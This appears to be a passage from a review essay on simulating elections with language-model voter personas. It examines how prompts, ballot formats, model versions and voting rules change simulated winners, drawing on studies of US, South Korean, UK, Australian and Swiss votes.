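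Zhang and colleagues (2024) also found that answers can change with little effect on overall scores. They asked GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer either with or without an explanation. On vote-related questions, this changed the overall scores by about two points at most. But a score that weights rare and common answers equally fell from 81 to 64 for GPT-4o-mini and from 80 to 63 for Claude when the personas were biographies. When the personas were lists, it fell by almost 10 points for Claude and about 1 for GPT-4o-mini.

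Explanations made these two models worse at predicting rare answers, but reasoning made Qwen2.5-7B better at it. In the parliament, Qwen2.5-7B correctly identified 199 abstentions with reasoning and 19 without. The effect of the answer format seems to depend on the model and the task. It matters most when options that few people choose can affect the result, as in elections with several parties or the option of not voting.

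Kreutner and colleagues also tested whether the slant of the speeches they supplied as context affected the votes. About two thirds of the speeches supported the proposals, so they had Llama 3.1 70B rewrite each speech to argue the opposite. Without a persona, Llama then supported 32 proposals, down from 43. The two Qwen models did not change their votes.

With personas, members of the far-left and far-right groups switched to voting against proposals much more often, while members of the centrist groups, whose positions resemble the model's defaults, mostly kept their votes. If the same holds for an electorate, slanted context will mainly affect voters whose views differ from the model's default positions, and the size of the shift will depend on how many such voters there are. Kreutner and colleagues acknowledge a possible confounder, which is that the rewritten speeches may also have differed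 in length and style.

### Paraphrases and a newer model

Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space*, studied 14 small open-weight models to find out why paraphrasing a prompt changes their answers. They identified parts of each model that promote words linked to six German parties, and measured how strongly different personas activated those parts. From this they derived a distribution of support over the parties for each group of voters, such as women or people with degrees. They then measured how much the distribution changed when they paraphrased the persona.

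Across the models, there was no consistent relationship between how evenly a group's support was divided and how much its answers moved when the prompt was reworded. Evenly divided groups moved most in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but least in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A researcher therefore cannot infer a model's sensitivity to wording from the spread of its answers. Ball and colleagues do not report a vote total for each paraphrase, so their results do not show whether any paraphrase would have changed the leading party.

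Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The best evidence on a 2026 model comes from Qi and colleagues, who tested two longer prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, for comparison, on the older Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One added an instruction to consider individual factors such as ideology, and to avoid under-representing the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community. The other put these two aims into separate blocks before asking for the vote. The table gives the error in the overall Democratic share, in percentage points:

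| Model and election | Basic prompt | Added instruction | Separate blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2012 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Claude, 2016 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Claude, 2020 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Llama, 2012 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Llama, 2016 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama, 2020 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

For the 2012 election, the separate blocks nearly doubled Claude's error, making it large enough to reverse a lead of up to 10 points instead of 5.2. The same prompt cut Llama's error by more than three quarters. In Georgia, too, a change that improved one model's total made another's worse.

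The overall estimate can also improve while estimates for individual groups get worse. In 2020, the added instruction reduced Claude's overall error from 3.1 to 2.6 points but raised its overestimate of the Democratic share among Native American voters from 12.4 to 25.8 points. That group is too small to affect the total much. The instruction assumes that members of a racial group share a preference, and Claude's answers moved toward a shared preference.

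The number of changed votes would also have been a misleading measure. For the 2020 election, the separate blocks changed the votes of 338 of Llama's 5,141 simulated voters, but 175 moved to the Democrat and 163 to the Republican, so the totals barely changed. Qi and colleagues also altered Llama's internal activations without changing the prompt. This changed a similar number of votes, 367, but 315 of them went to the Democrat, and the overall error rose from 1.4 to 6.6 points.

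Claude's totals moved by about 2.4 points at most, far less than the swings in Pennsylvania. Newer models may be more stable, but there are two other likely reasons. Qi and colleagues' personas state the voter's ideology, which determines many votes regardless of the rest of the prompt, and their prompts add no information about the candidates. None of the studies described here has separated these explanations by running the eight Pennsylvania contexts on a 2026 model, with and without ideology in the personas.

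## Tests on past and live elections with several models

Kang had four models vote as the same 5,000 simulated voters in six South Korean elections and compared each model's winner with the real one. The voters were based on census data, with ideologies matched to Gallup Korea's figures. The main model was Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. The others were EXAONE-4.0-32B, which the South Korean company LG trained on a lot of Korean text, and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B.

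In the table, "Democratic" means the progressive Democratic Party, and "conservative" means the People Power Party or its predecessors:

| Election | Real winner | Qwen3 | EXAONE | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, president | Democratic | Democratic | Democratic | Democratic | Democratic |
| 2020, parliament | Democratic | Conservative | Democratic | Democratic | Democratic |
| March 2022, president | Conservative | Conservative | Conservative | Democratic | Democratic |
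| June 2022, local | Conservative | Democratic | Conservative | Democratic | Conservative |
| 2024, parliament | Democratic | Conservative | Democratic | Conservative | Democratic |
| 2025, president | Democratic | Democratic | Conservative | Democratic | Democratic |

The models predicted different winners in four of the five elections in Kang's main backtest. They also split two against two on the 2022 local election for the heads of 17 provinces and large cities, which Kang kept separate. Not all of these races were close, as the conservatives won the local election by 10 points and the Democrats won the 2025 presidential election by 8.3. Final opinion polls picked the winner in all five main elections, but no model got all five right.

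The models differed most on the 2025 election. Qwen3 gave the Democrat, Lee Jae-myung, 61.3% and the conservative, Kim Moon-soo, 38.7%. EXAONE gave Kim 58.4% and Lee 41.6%. Lee actually won 49.4% to Kim's 41.2%, with most of the rest going to a candidate Kang left off the simulated ballot. Lee's real share of the votes for the two main candidates was 54.5%, so Qwen3 put him about 7 points too high and EXAONE about 13 too low. The standard error with 5,000 voters is only about 0.7 points.

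The models' partisan lean changed from one election to another. Qwen3 wrongly picked the conservatives in both parliamentary elections, then wrongly picked the Democrats in the local one. Llama also made mistakes in both directions. A model's error in one election is therefore a poor guide to its error in the next. This makes such errors hard to correct, although Kang trained a calibration adapter for this purpose.

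Kang recounted the two parliamentary elections with each voter weighted by the real turnout of their age group. The weighting did not change the winner in any of the eight runs, and it moved the average error by at most 0.8 points.

### How moderates decide the total

Nearly all the difference between Qwen3 and EXAONE in 2025 comes from moderates. In Kang's electorate, 26% of voters are progressive, 48% moderate and 26% conservative. If all progressives vote Democratic, all conservatives vote conservative, and a proportion m of moderates vote Democratic, then

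Democratic share = 26% + 48% × m

Kang reports m for two of the models, so we can compare this formula with the simulated totals:

| Run | Moderates voting Democratic | Share from the formula | Simulated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 2017 | 95% | 71.6% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3, 2020 | 56% | 52.9% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3, 2022 presidential | 45% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3, 2024 | 44% | 47.1% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3, 2025 | 74% | 61.5% | 61.3% |
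| EXAONE, 2025 | 32% | 41.4% | 41.6% |

The formula is within 0.3 points of the simulation in five of the six runs. The exception is 2020, when about 8% of the simulated votes went to smaller parties. So in the other runs, the progressives and conservatives voted almost entirely as their personas implied, and the choice of model affected little besides how the moderates split. In 2025, the two models differed by 42 points on the moderates, which should change the total by 20 points, and their simulated totals differed by 19.7 points.

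The description of moderates in the prompt therefore has a very large effect. In Kang's first experiments, 97% of moderates voted for progressive candidates. Kang then added party cues, a more balanced description of moderates, an instruction not to answer from an AI's perspective, and a reminder to vote in line with the persona's ideology. After these changes, Kang writes, moderates split about evenly. A fall from 97% to 50% lowers the Democratic total by

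0.48 × 47 = 22.6 points

This is more than the real margin in any of the six elections. The measured effect is somewhat smaller, a fall of about 18 points, because moderates voted Democratic 59% of the time on average across ten runs with the finished prompt. The runs ranged from 28% to 95%, so the new wording did not reliably produce an even split.

If ideology determines most votes, other traits can have only a limited effect. In the 2022 presidential exit poll, support for the conservative Yoon Suk Yeol was 24.9 points higher among men in their twenties than among women of the same age. Qwen3 and EXAONE produced gaps of only 6 to 7 points. Claude, by contrast, exaggerated the gender gap in the American simulations by Qi and colleagues.

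The simulations also understated regional differences. Across the four models, the simulated parliamentary elections underestimated the Democrats by about 30 points in their stronghold, South Jeolla, and the conservatives by 25 to 28 points in theirs, Daegu. Kang argues that the totals lean conservative because the conservative southeast has more voters than the Jeolla region. But underestimating the conservatives in the larger region should push the total towards the Democrats, so the lean must have another cause.

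### Right for the wrong reason

Kang also tested how much the full prompt helped. Qwen3 and EXAONE repeated the five main elections with a plain prompt, which listed a Korean voter's demographics and asked for a choice. The errors below are the average distance between simulated and real vote shares, in percentage points:

| Election and model | Error, full prompt | Error, plain prompt | Winner, full prompt | Winner, plain prompt |
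|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Qwen3 | 13.3 | 31.6 | Right | Right |
| 2017, EXAONE | 12.5 | 18.8 | Right | Right |
| 2020, Qwen3 | 5.3 | 46.5 | Wrong | Right |
| 2020, EXAONE | 4.1 | 44.8 | Right | Right |
| 2022, Qwen3 | 2.1 | 48.2 | Right | Wrong |
| 2022, EXAONE | 6.4 | 26.1 | Right | Wrong |
| 2024, Qwen3 | 4.4 | 49.1 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2024, EXAONE | 3.3 | 46.4 | Right | Right |
| 2025, Qwen3 | 7.1 | 15.5 | Right | Right |
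| 2025, EXAONE | 12.5 | 41.3 | Wrong | Right |

Each prompt gave the correct winner in seven of the ten pairs of model and election, but switching prompts changed whether the predicted winner was correct in four of the ten. The average error was 7.1 points with the full prompt and 36.8 with the plain one.

Kang describes the plain prompt as "right for the wrong reason". With it, the Democrats won nine of the ten simulated runs, often by a landslide, and they won four of the five real elections. Always predicting a Democratic victory would have given the right winner in eight of the ten runs, more than with either prompt. In 2020, nearly all of Qwen3's voters chose the Democrats under the plain prompt, and the Democrats did win. The full prompt brought the vote shares much closer to the real result but put the conservatives ahead by 46.4% to 45.5%. With 5,000 voters, that lead is smaller than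 its standard error.

The plain prompt produced only one conservative victory, in the 2024 parliamentary election, when 2% of Qwen3's moderates voted Democratic, compared with 100% in 2020. "Progressive bias" therefore does not fully describe the problem. With so little to distinguish one voter from another, the model may give nearly everyone the same vote, and the party that receives it can change between elections.

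The plain prompt also seems to have left out each voter's ideology. If so, the improvement may come more from telling the model which voters are conservative than from the instructions against bias. Testing this would require a third prompt that states ideology but leaves out those instructions.

The figure of 36.8 is probably too high. For 2022, the full prompt's error is an average over three candidates. Averaged the same way, the plain prompt's error would have been 34.4 points if every simulated voter had chosen Lee, yet Kang reports 48.2 for Qwen3. The 2017 figure of 31.6 is also higher than an average over all five candidates could be. Kang may have averaged the plain prompt's errors over fewer candidates. If so, the full prompt would still be far more accurate, but by less than the reported factor of five.

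### Changes to the ballot and the scenario

The largest error with the full prompt was in 2017, when Qwen3 gave the centrist Ahn Cheol-soo 0.9% instead of his real 21.4%. To find out why, Kang searched the simulated voters' written reasons for Ahn's name. Qwen3's voters mentioned him 10.6% of the time but rarely chose him when they did. EXAONE also gave Ahn 0.9%, but because its voters hardly ever mentioned him. Of those who did, 97% voted for him.

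Kang then rewrote the scenario for Qwen3. The new version listed Ahn first, described his pledges in as much detail as those of the two main candidates, and presented the election as a three-way race, as polls at the time had shown. Ahn's share rose to 18.8%. The share of the winner, the Democrat Moon Jae-in, fell from 71.2% to 52.7%, compared with his real share of 41.1%. The average error fell from 13.3 to 5.1 points.

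Moon won either way, but his lead over the runner-up shrank from 43.8 to 26.4 points. This 17.4-point change is larger than the real margin in any of the six elections. Everything Kang added was public before election day, so a researcher could have justified either version in advance.

Adding a candidate to the ballot did change a winner. In 2025, Kang had first offered only Lee Jae-myung and Kim, then added Lee Jun-seok, who had won 8.3% of the real vote. Kang gives results with both ballots for three models:

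| Model | Two candidates | Three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Lee Jae-myung 72.9%, Kim 27.1% | Lee Jae-myung 58.6%, Kim 27.6%, Lee Jun-seok 13.8% |
| DeepSeek | Lee Jae-myung 63.7%, Kim 36.3% | Lee Jae-myung 33.2%, Kim 35.0%, Lee Jun-seok 31.8% |
| EXAONE | Lee Jae-myung 41.6%, Kim 58.4% | Lee Jae-myung 31.1%, Kim 43.9%, Lee Jun-seok 25.0% |

With DeepSeek, the more complete ballot turned a 27-point lead for the real winner into a narrow lead for Kim. All three models gave Lee Jun-seok too many votes, whereas all four models in the simulations of the 2017 election gave Ahn too few. Because the errors on third candidates went in opposite directions, a researcher would struggle to correct for them in advance.

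Finally, Kang replaced the national vote of 2024 with separate contests in 244 constituencies, using the real candidates' names. In the national version, Qwen3 had put the conservatives ahead by 50% to 47%. By constituency, it gave the Democrats 124 seats and the conservatives 118. The Democrats also came first in the real results in those constituencies, but by 155 seats to 86.

This is weaker evidence for simulating each constituency than it may seem. Qwen3 picked the wrong winner in 79 of the 244 seats, and the result would have reversed again if four more seats had gone to the conservatives instead of the Democrats. If Kang used 5,000 simulated voters, as in the other runs, each constituency had only about 20. Samples that small would produce some errors by chance, but chance cannot easily explain all of them. Qwen3 was right in every constituency in strongholds such as North Gyeongsang,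 but in only 18% of those in South Chungcheong, where tossing a coin should get about half right. The errors there look more like a shift in the same direction across the province.

### Live elections in 2026

In June 2026, voters in Makerfield, near Manchester, elected a new member of parliament. The main candidates were Andy Burnham of Labour, the mayor of Greater Manchester, and Robert Kenyon of the right-wing party Reform UK. Reskilled's *Simulating the Makerfield by-election with LLMs* (2026) appeared after the polls closed but before the count, so its simulation could not have drawn on a model's memory of the result.

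Reskilled had four models vote as the same 42,265 people. Each persona included age, gender, ethnicity and a rough measure of household deprivation. For each persona, the model also received a page of context on the election, national polls and recent local results, followed by the 14 candidates in random order.

Burnham won the real election by about 9,000 votes, with Kenyon second. In the simulations, Burnham won only with GPT 5.4-mini, by a margin close to the real one. Kenyon won with DeepSeek v4-flash, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1-flash-lite, and with Grok and Gemini the Green candidate also finished ahead of Burnham.

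This is the clearest evidence from recent models that changing the model can change the winner. All four models had the same personas and instructions, and with more than 42,000 voters the standard error of a candidate's share is at most about 0.25 points. Going with the majority of the models would have given the wrong winner. However, all four were fairly cheap to run, and Reskilled found the strongest models too expensive to test. The page of context may also have helped Reform, which was doing well nationally and had just made large gains in local elections. A run without that page would have shown how much it mattered.

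Prediction markets did better than three of the four models. At 2pm on polling day, Polymarket gave Burnham a 94% chance of winning. Few simulated voters chose Restore Britain, a party founded in February 2026 that finished third. The prompt listed its candidate, but the models' training data may have contained little or nothing about the party.

The November 2026 election in the Australian state of Victoria was another difficult test for simulations, because a third party had become popular there too. Alexander set out to forecast it with census-based personas and news articles as context. The abstract gives the design but no predicted seats or votes, and no information on which settings changed the forecast.

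The Queenslander's *Premier-elect Jess Wilson to be sworn in after win* (2026) reports a landslide for Wilson's party over Labor. According to HeadTopics' *Jess Wilson becomes Victorian premier as Labor falls to four seats*, her Liberal–National Coalition won about four fifths of the 88 seats in Victoria's lower house with 35.7% of first preferences. Labor fell from 56 seats to four. One Nation, a right-wing populist party, won 20% of first preferences but only one seat. About half a dozen seats were still in doubt, and the Victorian Electoral Commission's *2026 state election* (2026) describes the published results as progressive.

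First preferences alone would have predicted this result poorly. Victorians rank the candidates, and when a candidate is eliminated, their ballots pass to the next choice. A seat forecast therefore also depends on simulated second and third choices, which is presumably why Alexander asks each persona for a complete ballot.

The best-documented experiment with language models on the November 2026 US midterms simulated a news broadcast rather than voters. Rational Ground's *We Built Our Own Election Forecast* (2026) explains that Claude and ChatGPT wrote scenes in which a television presenter announces the winner of a race. The idea came from a 2024 study by the economists Van Pham and Scott Cunningham, who found that ChatGPT predicted better when asked to tell a story set in the future than when asked directly for a prediction.

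The scenes covered 123 races in two versions. One gave only the candidates and the date, and the other added polls and campaign finance figures. Rational Ground's *The AIs Have Started Calling Races. Here’s What They Said* reports the first two days. Without polls, both models' scenes mostly had Republicans winning the Senate races in Texas, Ohio and Kansas. With polls, the winner was usually whoever was ahead. In Texas, all 24 clear scenes with polls had the Democrat, James Talarico, winning, although Rational Ground's forecast gave him a 65% chance.

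Claude declined to name a winner in about 45% of the scenes without polls and 17% of those with polls, while ChatGPT never declined. If a model refuses more often when a particular party is likely to win, leaving out the refusals will distort the count.

Strength In Numbers' *Democrats win U.S. House, Senate in biggest incumbent-party defeat since Watergate* (2026) reports an early count that gave the Democrats at least 55 of the 100 Senate seats. The Republican lean of the scenes without polls was therefore probably misleading overall, though confirming this would require scoring each race. Better results with polls would also be weak evidence that the models understand voters, because the polls already showed who was leading.

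### The same model on a different day

Repeating a simulation later may give different answers even with the same prompt and model name. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, tracked such changes from July to November 2024. They put more than 12,000 questions about the election to 12 models, most of them daily. To limit random variation, they set the temperature to 0, or to 0.1 for the three models they had connected to a search engine.

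The researchers converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar lists, then measured how far each day's answer was from the model's average over the whole period. Some models' answers fluctuated from day to day, and several models' answers changed suddenly and stayed different. These sudden changes occurred on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October, even in models without internet access.

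The October jump happened because OpenAI had moved the name "gpt-4o" from its May version to its August version. The September jumps are harder to explain. The 3 September jump affected several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Cen and colleagues had requested a fixed, dated version. They also switched to a different Perplexity model that day, so a change in their own software could also be the cause.

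Many of the changes were small. For example, before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically began its refusals to predict vote shares by saying that an accurate prediction was impossible, and afterwards it began with an apology. Such a change would not affect a simulated vote, but a new version can also change winners, as it did with Qwen-Max in the swing states.

Cen and colleagues also found that one model could imply different winners depending on the question. Many models refused to predict the election, so the researchers asked how all voters, Harris voters and Trump voters would each answer exit poll questions. Suppose a model expects 60% of Harris voters, 20% of Trump voters and 36% of all voters to agree with a statement. Ignoring other candidates, Harris's implied share h must satisfy

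60h + 20(1 − h) = 36

so h is 0.4, and Trump is ahead. According to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*, GPT-4o's answers about taxes and inflation implied that Trump supporters were more typical of voters, while its answers about education, immigration and racial equality implied the same of Harris supporters. A researcher who used this method with only one topic could have found either candidate ahead.

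More recent monitoring suggests that refusal rates can also change quickly. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes a system that repeats the same questions every week. In September 2025, while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion, then returned to its usual rate a week later. Metaxa and Engler cannot establish the cause. A simulation that used abortion as context that week might have lost some of its simulated voters to refusals, and nobody could later find out how the model would have answered on another day.

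Kang's simulations are less exposed to this problem because the models ran on local computers. A company can change or withdraw a model it hosts, but another researcher with the same model files can rerun Kang's simulations years later.

### What backtests cannot settle

Kang's main model picked all three presidential winners, but tossing a coin would do so one time in eight. Kang gives a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 100% for the model's success rate. EXAONE and DeepSeek each picked five of the six winners in the full set of elections, only one more than they would have picked by always predicting a Democratic victory. If four models guessed at random and independently, the chance that at least one would get five or more right would be about 37%.

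A backtest on one American election provides 51 results, but these are not independent tests, because an error that affects the whole country can affect many states at once. The number of correct winners can also be misleading. In the 15 battleground states, Duan and colleagues' decision model picked 12 winners correctly and GPT-4o-mini picked 11, even though the decision model had larger errors in vote share.

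The model may also have learned the result during training. When Neruda and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for the outcome of the 2021 Czech election, its answer was off by an average of 0.5 points per party. Their best simulations, built from 3,880 individual voters, were off by about 2.5 points. The simulations' low error therefore does not prove that the model can predict votes from people's backgrounds, since a memorised result could have pulled its answers towards the real one. The researchers accept that simulation does not always improve on the model's prior knowledge of the national result, but they value the detail it adds, such as which parties attract similar voters.

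Knowledge of the result can also make a simulation worse. Kang suggests that the models underrated Ahn partly because articles written after the 2017 election treated him as a minor figure. This was probably not the main cause, since the rewritten scenario succeeded, but a proper test would need a model trained only on text from before the vote.

Researchers can also adjust a prompt until it fits past results, even without meaning to. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts on five past elections, and each prompt has an even chance of picking each winner, independently of the others. The chance that at least one prompt gets all five right is

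1 − (31/32)²⁰ = 47%

If the researcher publishes only that prompt, it will look perfect but predict the next election no better than a coin flip. Similar prompts would give related results, so the real chance of finding such a prompt would usually be lower, but the problem remains.

Kang reports the earlier prompt and its failures, which shows that the final wording came after results from the tested elections. Kang also rewrote the 2017 scenario after seeing how badly the first version underrated Ahn. The 2022 local election is a partial check, because Kang kept it out of the adapter's training but may have used it while working on the prompt. Qwen3 picked the right winner in 14 of 17 regions in the March 2022 presidential election. In the local elections three months later, it was right in 10 of 17 and gave the Democrats 12 regions instead of the five they won.

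## Whether the voting rule can absorb the errors

Some researchers argue that a good voting rule can make up for poor predictions of individual votes. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) found in *Generative AI voting* that model-generated votes match human votes much better in the overall result than vote by vote. The results matched most closely under rules that give minorities a proportional say. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) presents such rules as a safeguard against AI biases.

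Majumdar and colleagues simulated the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, with voters based on ANES respondents. They also simulated City Idea, a 2023 vote in the Swiss town of Aarau on how to spend 50,000 francs, in which residents each distributed 10 points among 33 projects. For City Idea, they simulated the 505 voters who had also answered a survey, and 3,314 residents who had voted on five invented projects in that survey.

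The study reports more than 50,000 simulated voters and 363 elections, but it counts each combination of model, persona, ballot format and voting rule as a separate election. All 363 come from three US presidential elections and two votes in the town of Aarau. The study compares voting rules only on the Aarau votes, because the US simulations used only a simple majority.

### Three ways to spend a budget

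Suppose ten residents have 10,000 francs to spend and support these projects:

| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Pool repairs | 8,000 | Residents 1 to 6 |
| Benches | 2,000 | Residents 1 to 5 |
| Library books | 3,000 | Residents 7 to 10 |

The usual rule, utilitarian greedy, funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. The pool and the benches win, and residents 7 to 10 get nothing.

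The method of equal shares gives each resident 1,000 francs, which can go only to projects that the resident supports. The pool's supporters together have 6,000 francs, which is too little to pay for it. The benches cost each of their supporters 400 francs and the books cost each of theirs 750, so both win. That leaves 5,000 francs unspent. *Streamlining Equal Shares* (2025) discusses completion methods for spending such leftovers. Using one adds another choice to the counting procedure.

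Under Phragmén's sequential rule, all residents start with nothing and receive money at the same steady rate. A project wins as soon as its supporters can together afford it, and their balances then return to zero. The benches win when each resident has received 400 francs, and the books win when each has received 750. The pool would come next, but it no longer fits the budget.

If a model misses two of the six votes for the pool and adds one for the books, the greedy rule picks the benches and the books instead of the pool and the benches. The other two rules give the same result as before.

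### What the Aarau results measure

To compare two results, Majumdar and colleagues look at every pair of projects in which one won and the other lost in the human vote. Consistency is the share of these pairs that come out the same way in the simulation, which works out as

consistency = share of human winners that still win × share of human losers that still lose

In the example, the greedy rule scores 0% because only one of the two winners still wins and the only loser now wins. Equal shares scores 100%.

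The researchers scored individual ballots in a similar way. Consistency averaged 84.5% in the US elections, 28% with the five survey projects and only 5.7% with the 33 real ones. By the formula above, choosing three of the 33 projects at random would score about 9% against a human ballot with three projects. The simulated Aarau ballots therefore seem no better than random guesses, even though the personas included the kinds of project each resident supported.

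Results under equal shares and Phragmén's rule had an average consistency of 69.9%, reported in the study as 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule. Equal shares usually selects more winners than the greedy rule, which can raise consistency. When the researchers counted only as many equal-shares winners as the greedy rule had, the advantage of equal shares fell to 22.8%.

Majumdar and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage largely to cost. Under equal shares, cheap projects need little support, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. Costs in Aarau varied enough for this to matter. Nineteen of the cheapest projects together cost 47,000 francs, while a water playground and a series of climate events would have cost 49,000.

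This kind of stability is weak evidence that the simulation represents residents well. A rule that ignored the ballots and funded the cheapest projects would score 100% with any model. Running equal shares on random ballots would show how much of the 69.9% comes from project costs alone.

There is better evidence that equal shares copes with missing voters. When the researchers removed half of the real voters at random, the set of winners changed by 1.9 projects on average under equal shares and by 3.6 under the greedy rule. But unlike random removal, a model's errors may favour particular projects.

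Adding model predictions to real answers can also improve an estimate of collective preferences. Gudiño-Rosero's models correctly predicted 70% to 77% of choices between two policies. When fewer than 30% of participants had answered, adding predictions for the others gave a better estimate than the answers alone.

### Ballot formats and the order of projects

Yang and colleagues found in an earlier experiment that changing the ballot format could greatly alter a model's collective choice. They simulated the Zurich students using four formats: approve any number of projects, approve exactly five, distribute ten points, or rank five. They compared the project rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, two rankings put a proportion (1 + τ)/2 of project pairs in the same order.

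| Voters | Average τ between formats | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Human students | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.71 | 85.5% |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.45 | 72.5% |

Reversing the list of projects had a larger effect on LLaMA-2. Its new ranking had a τ of −0.2 with the old one, so about 60% of pairs switched order. Reversing the list changed GPT-4 Turbo's ranking less, but when the researchers reversed only the project numbers, some of its lowest-ranked projects moved up. The problem wasn't visible in individual answers, since each came with a convincing explanation. Yang and colleagues had no human data on list order for comparison.

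Majumdar and colleagues, by contrast, found that the order of projects usually did not affect the ballots of the models they tested, but the ballot format did. GPT-4o mini's ballots were 74.3% consistent across formats, compared with 97.1% for humans. The format had less effect on the winners under equal shares, which gave results 12.2% more consistent across formats than the greedy rule did.

### When predicted rankings contain random errors

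Researchers who study virtual democracy ask more generally which voting rules can cope with mistaken predictions. In a virtual democracy, software predicts how particular people would vote on each new decision, so that nobody has to ask them every time. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) worked on such a system with a charity that distributes donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each made about 100 choices between two organisations that could receive a donation. The researchers used these choices to build a model of each person, which then ranked hundreds of organisations. The models predicted about 90% of pairwise choices correctly.

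Kahng and colleagues assume that each predicted ranking is a random distortion of that person's true ranking. The probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to

φ^d

where d is the number of pairs that the prediction puts in the wrong order. The parameter φ lies between 0 and 1, and higher values mean more errors. If φ is 0.5, two options that are next to each other in the true ranking come out in the right order 67% of the time. Errors for one voter are independent of errors for another.

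To see what this noise does, suppose that Maria Lund, a centrist, joins the race between Calder and Novak, and that 10,000 voters have these true preferences:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Calder | Lund | Novak |
| 3,500 | Novak | Lund | Calder |
| 2,500 | Lund | Calder | Novak |

The Borda count gives a candidate two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for third. Lund wins with 12,500 points to Calder's 10,500 and Novak's 7,000.

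If φ is 0.5, a voter's true first choice receives 1.43 points on average instead of 2, the true second choice still receives 1, and the true third choice receives 0.57 instead of 0. The expected totals are 11,071 for Lund, 10,214 for Calder and 8,714 for Novak. Lund's lead shrinks from 2,000 to 857 points, but its standard error is at most 200, so she almost always wins.

Kahng and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Take two options and any small positive number ε. If the first option's true Borda score is far enough ahead, the predicted votes of n people will put the two in the right order with a probability of at least

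1 − εⁿ

The chance of a mistake therefore falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. The lead must be larger when predictions are less accurate. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, no pair switched order when φ was 0.3 or less.

Rules that follow head-to-head majorities have no such guarantee. Suppose 55% of voters rank three options A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 55% to 45%. With φ at 0.5, the predictions put A above B for 67% of the first group and 24% of the second, so A's predicted support is

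0.55 × 67% + 0.45 × 24% = 47%

and B wins. The errors are independent, but they don't cancel, because the model more often confuses options that a voter ranks next to each other. A's supporters all have B in second place, while B's supporters have A last. Borda picks B with both the true and the predicted rankings. It is more stable here, but only because it already rejects the option that 55% of voters prefer to both others.

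Head-to-head rules may do better in ordinary elections than in this worst case. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) compared five rules on randomly generated elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters. The Borda rule and Copeland's rule, which compares candidates head to head, were the most robust to random changes in the votes, and plurality, which counts only first choices, was the least. In simulated elections, though, the more robust rules require the model to predict second and third choices as well as first ones.

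### A common shift under Borda

The guarantee for Borda depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that the model swaps Lund and Calder in the rankings of 1,100 of the 2,500 voters who prefer Lund, and gets every other ranking right. Each swap takes a point from Lund and gives one to Calder, so Calder wins by 11,600 to 11,400.

In general, this kind of shift reverses the result once the share of voters it affects exceeds half the average lead per voter. Lund leads by an average of 0.2 points per voter, so the threshold is 10%, however many voters there are.

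It is easier to assume that errors are independent in the food charity's case, because each person had a separate model trained on that person's own choices. In a simulated election, one language model usually answers for everyone. If it is wrong about how warehouse supervisors vote, it can make the same mistake for all of them.

Qi and colleagues, including Majumdar and Pournaras, use this distinction to qualify the earlier claim. They accept that counting votes absorbs random mistakes about individuals, but argue that mistakes shared by a group remain in the total. Claude underestimated the Democratic share among people with at most a high school education by 4.7, 7.6 and 10.8 points in the three elections. Claude and Llama both often underestimated it by 15 to 22 points among Hispanic men and among Hispanic voters with at most a high school education, although some of these groups were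 small.

In a two-candidate race, errors that are equally common on both sides shrink the lead. If the model gets a proportion e of each candidate's voters wrong, then on average

simulated lead = true lead × (1 − 2e)

If the simulation gets 15% of each candidate's voters wrong, Calder's 52% to 48% lead shrinks from 4 points to 2.8, and with enough voters she still wins. If it gets 18% of her voters and only 12% of Novak's wrong, its overall accuracy is about the same, but her share falls to 48.4% and she loses.

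No change between Borda, plurality and head-to-head counting can correct this, because all three give the same winner when there are only two candidates.

Proportional rules are also vulnerable to errors about a group. In the example with ten residents, suppose the model wrongly predicts that two of the four library supporters don't want the books. The other two have only 2,000 francs between them, so the books lose under equal shares. The rule can protect a minority only if the model predicts enough of that minority's votes correctly. Qi and colleagues did not test proportional rules, so we don't know how often the group errors they measured would make a minority lose in this way.

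### One winner and a close race

Majumdar and colleagues also compared simulated and human vote shares in the US elections. The same candidate led each time, but the size of the lead changed considerably:

| Election | Lead among respondents | Lead with GPT-3.5 | Lead with GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 17.8 points | 30.3 points | 25.6 points |
| 2016 | 4.0 points | 14.4 points | 8.8 points |
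| 2020 | 16.0 points | 12.3 points | 5.3 points |

GPT-4o mini reduced the 2020 lead by 10.7 points. The same error in 2016 would have reversed the result, but that year the model's error favored the leader. The simulations got the winner right because the leads were wide or the error favored the leader. Simple majority counting did not correct the vote shares.

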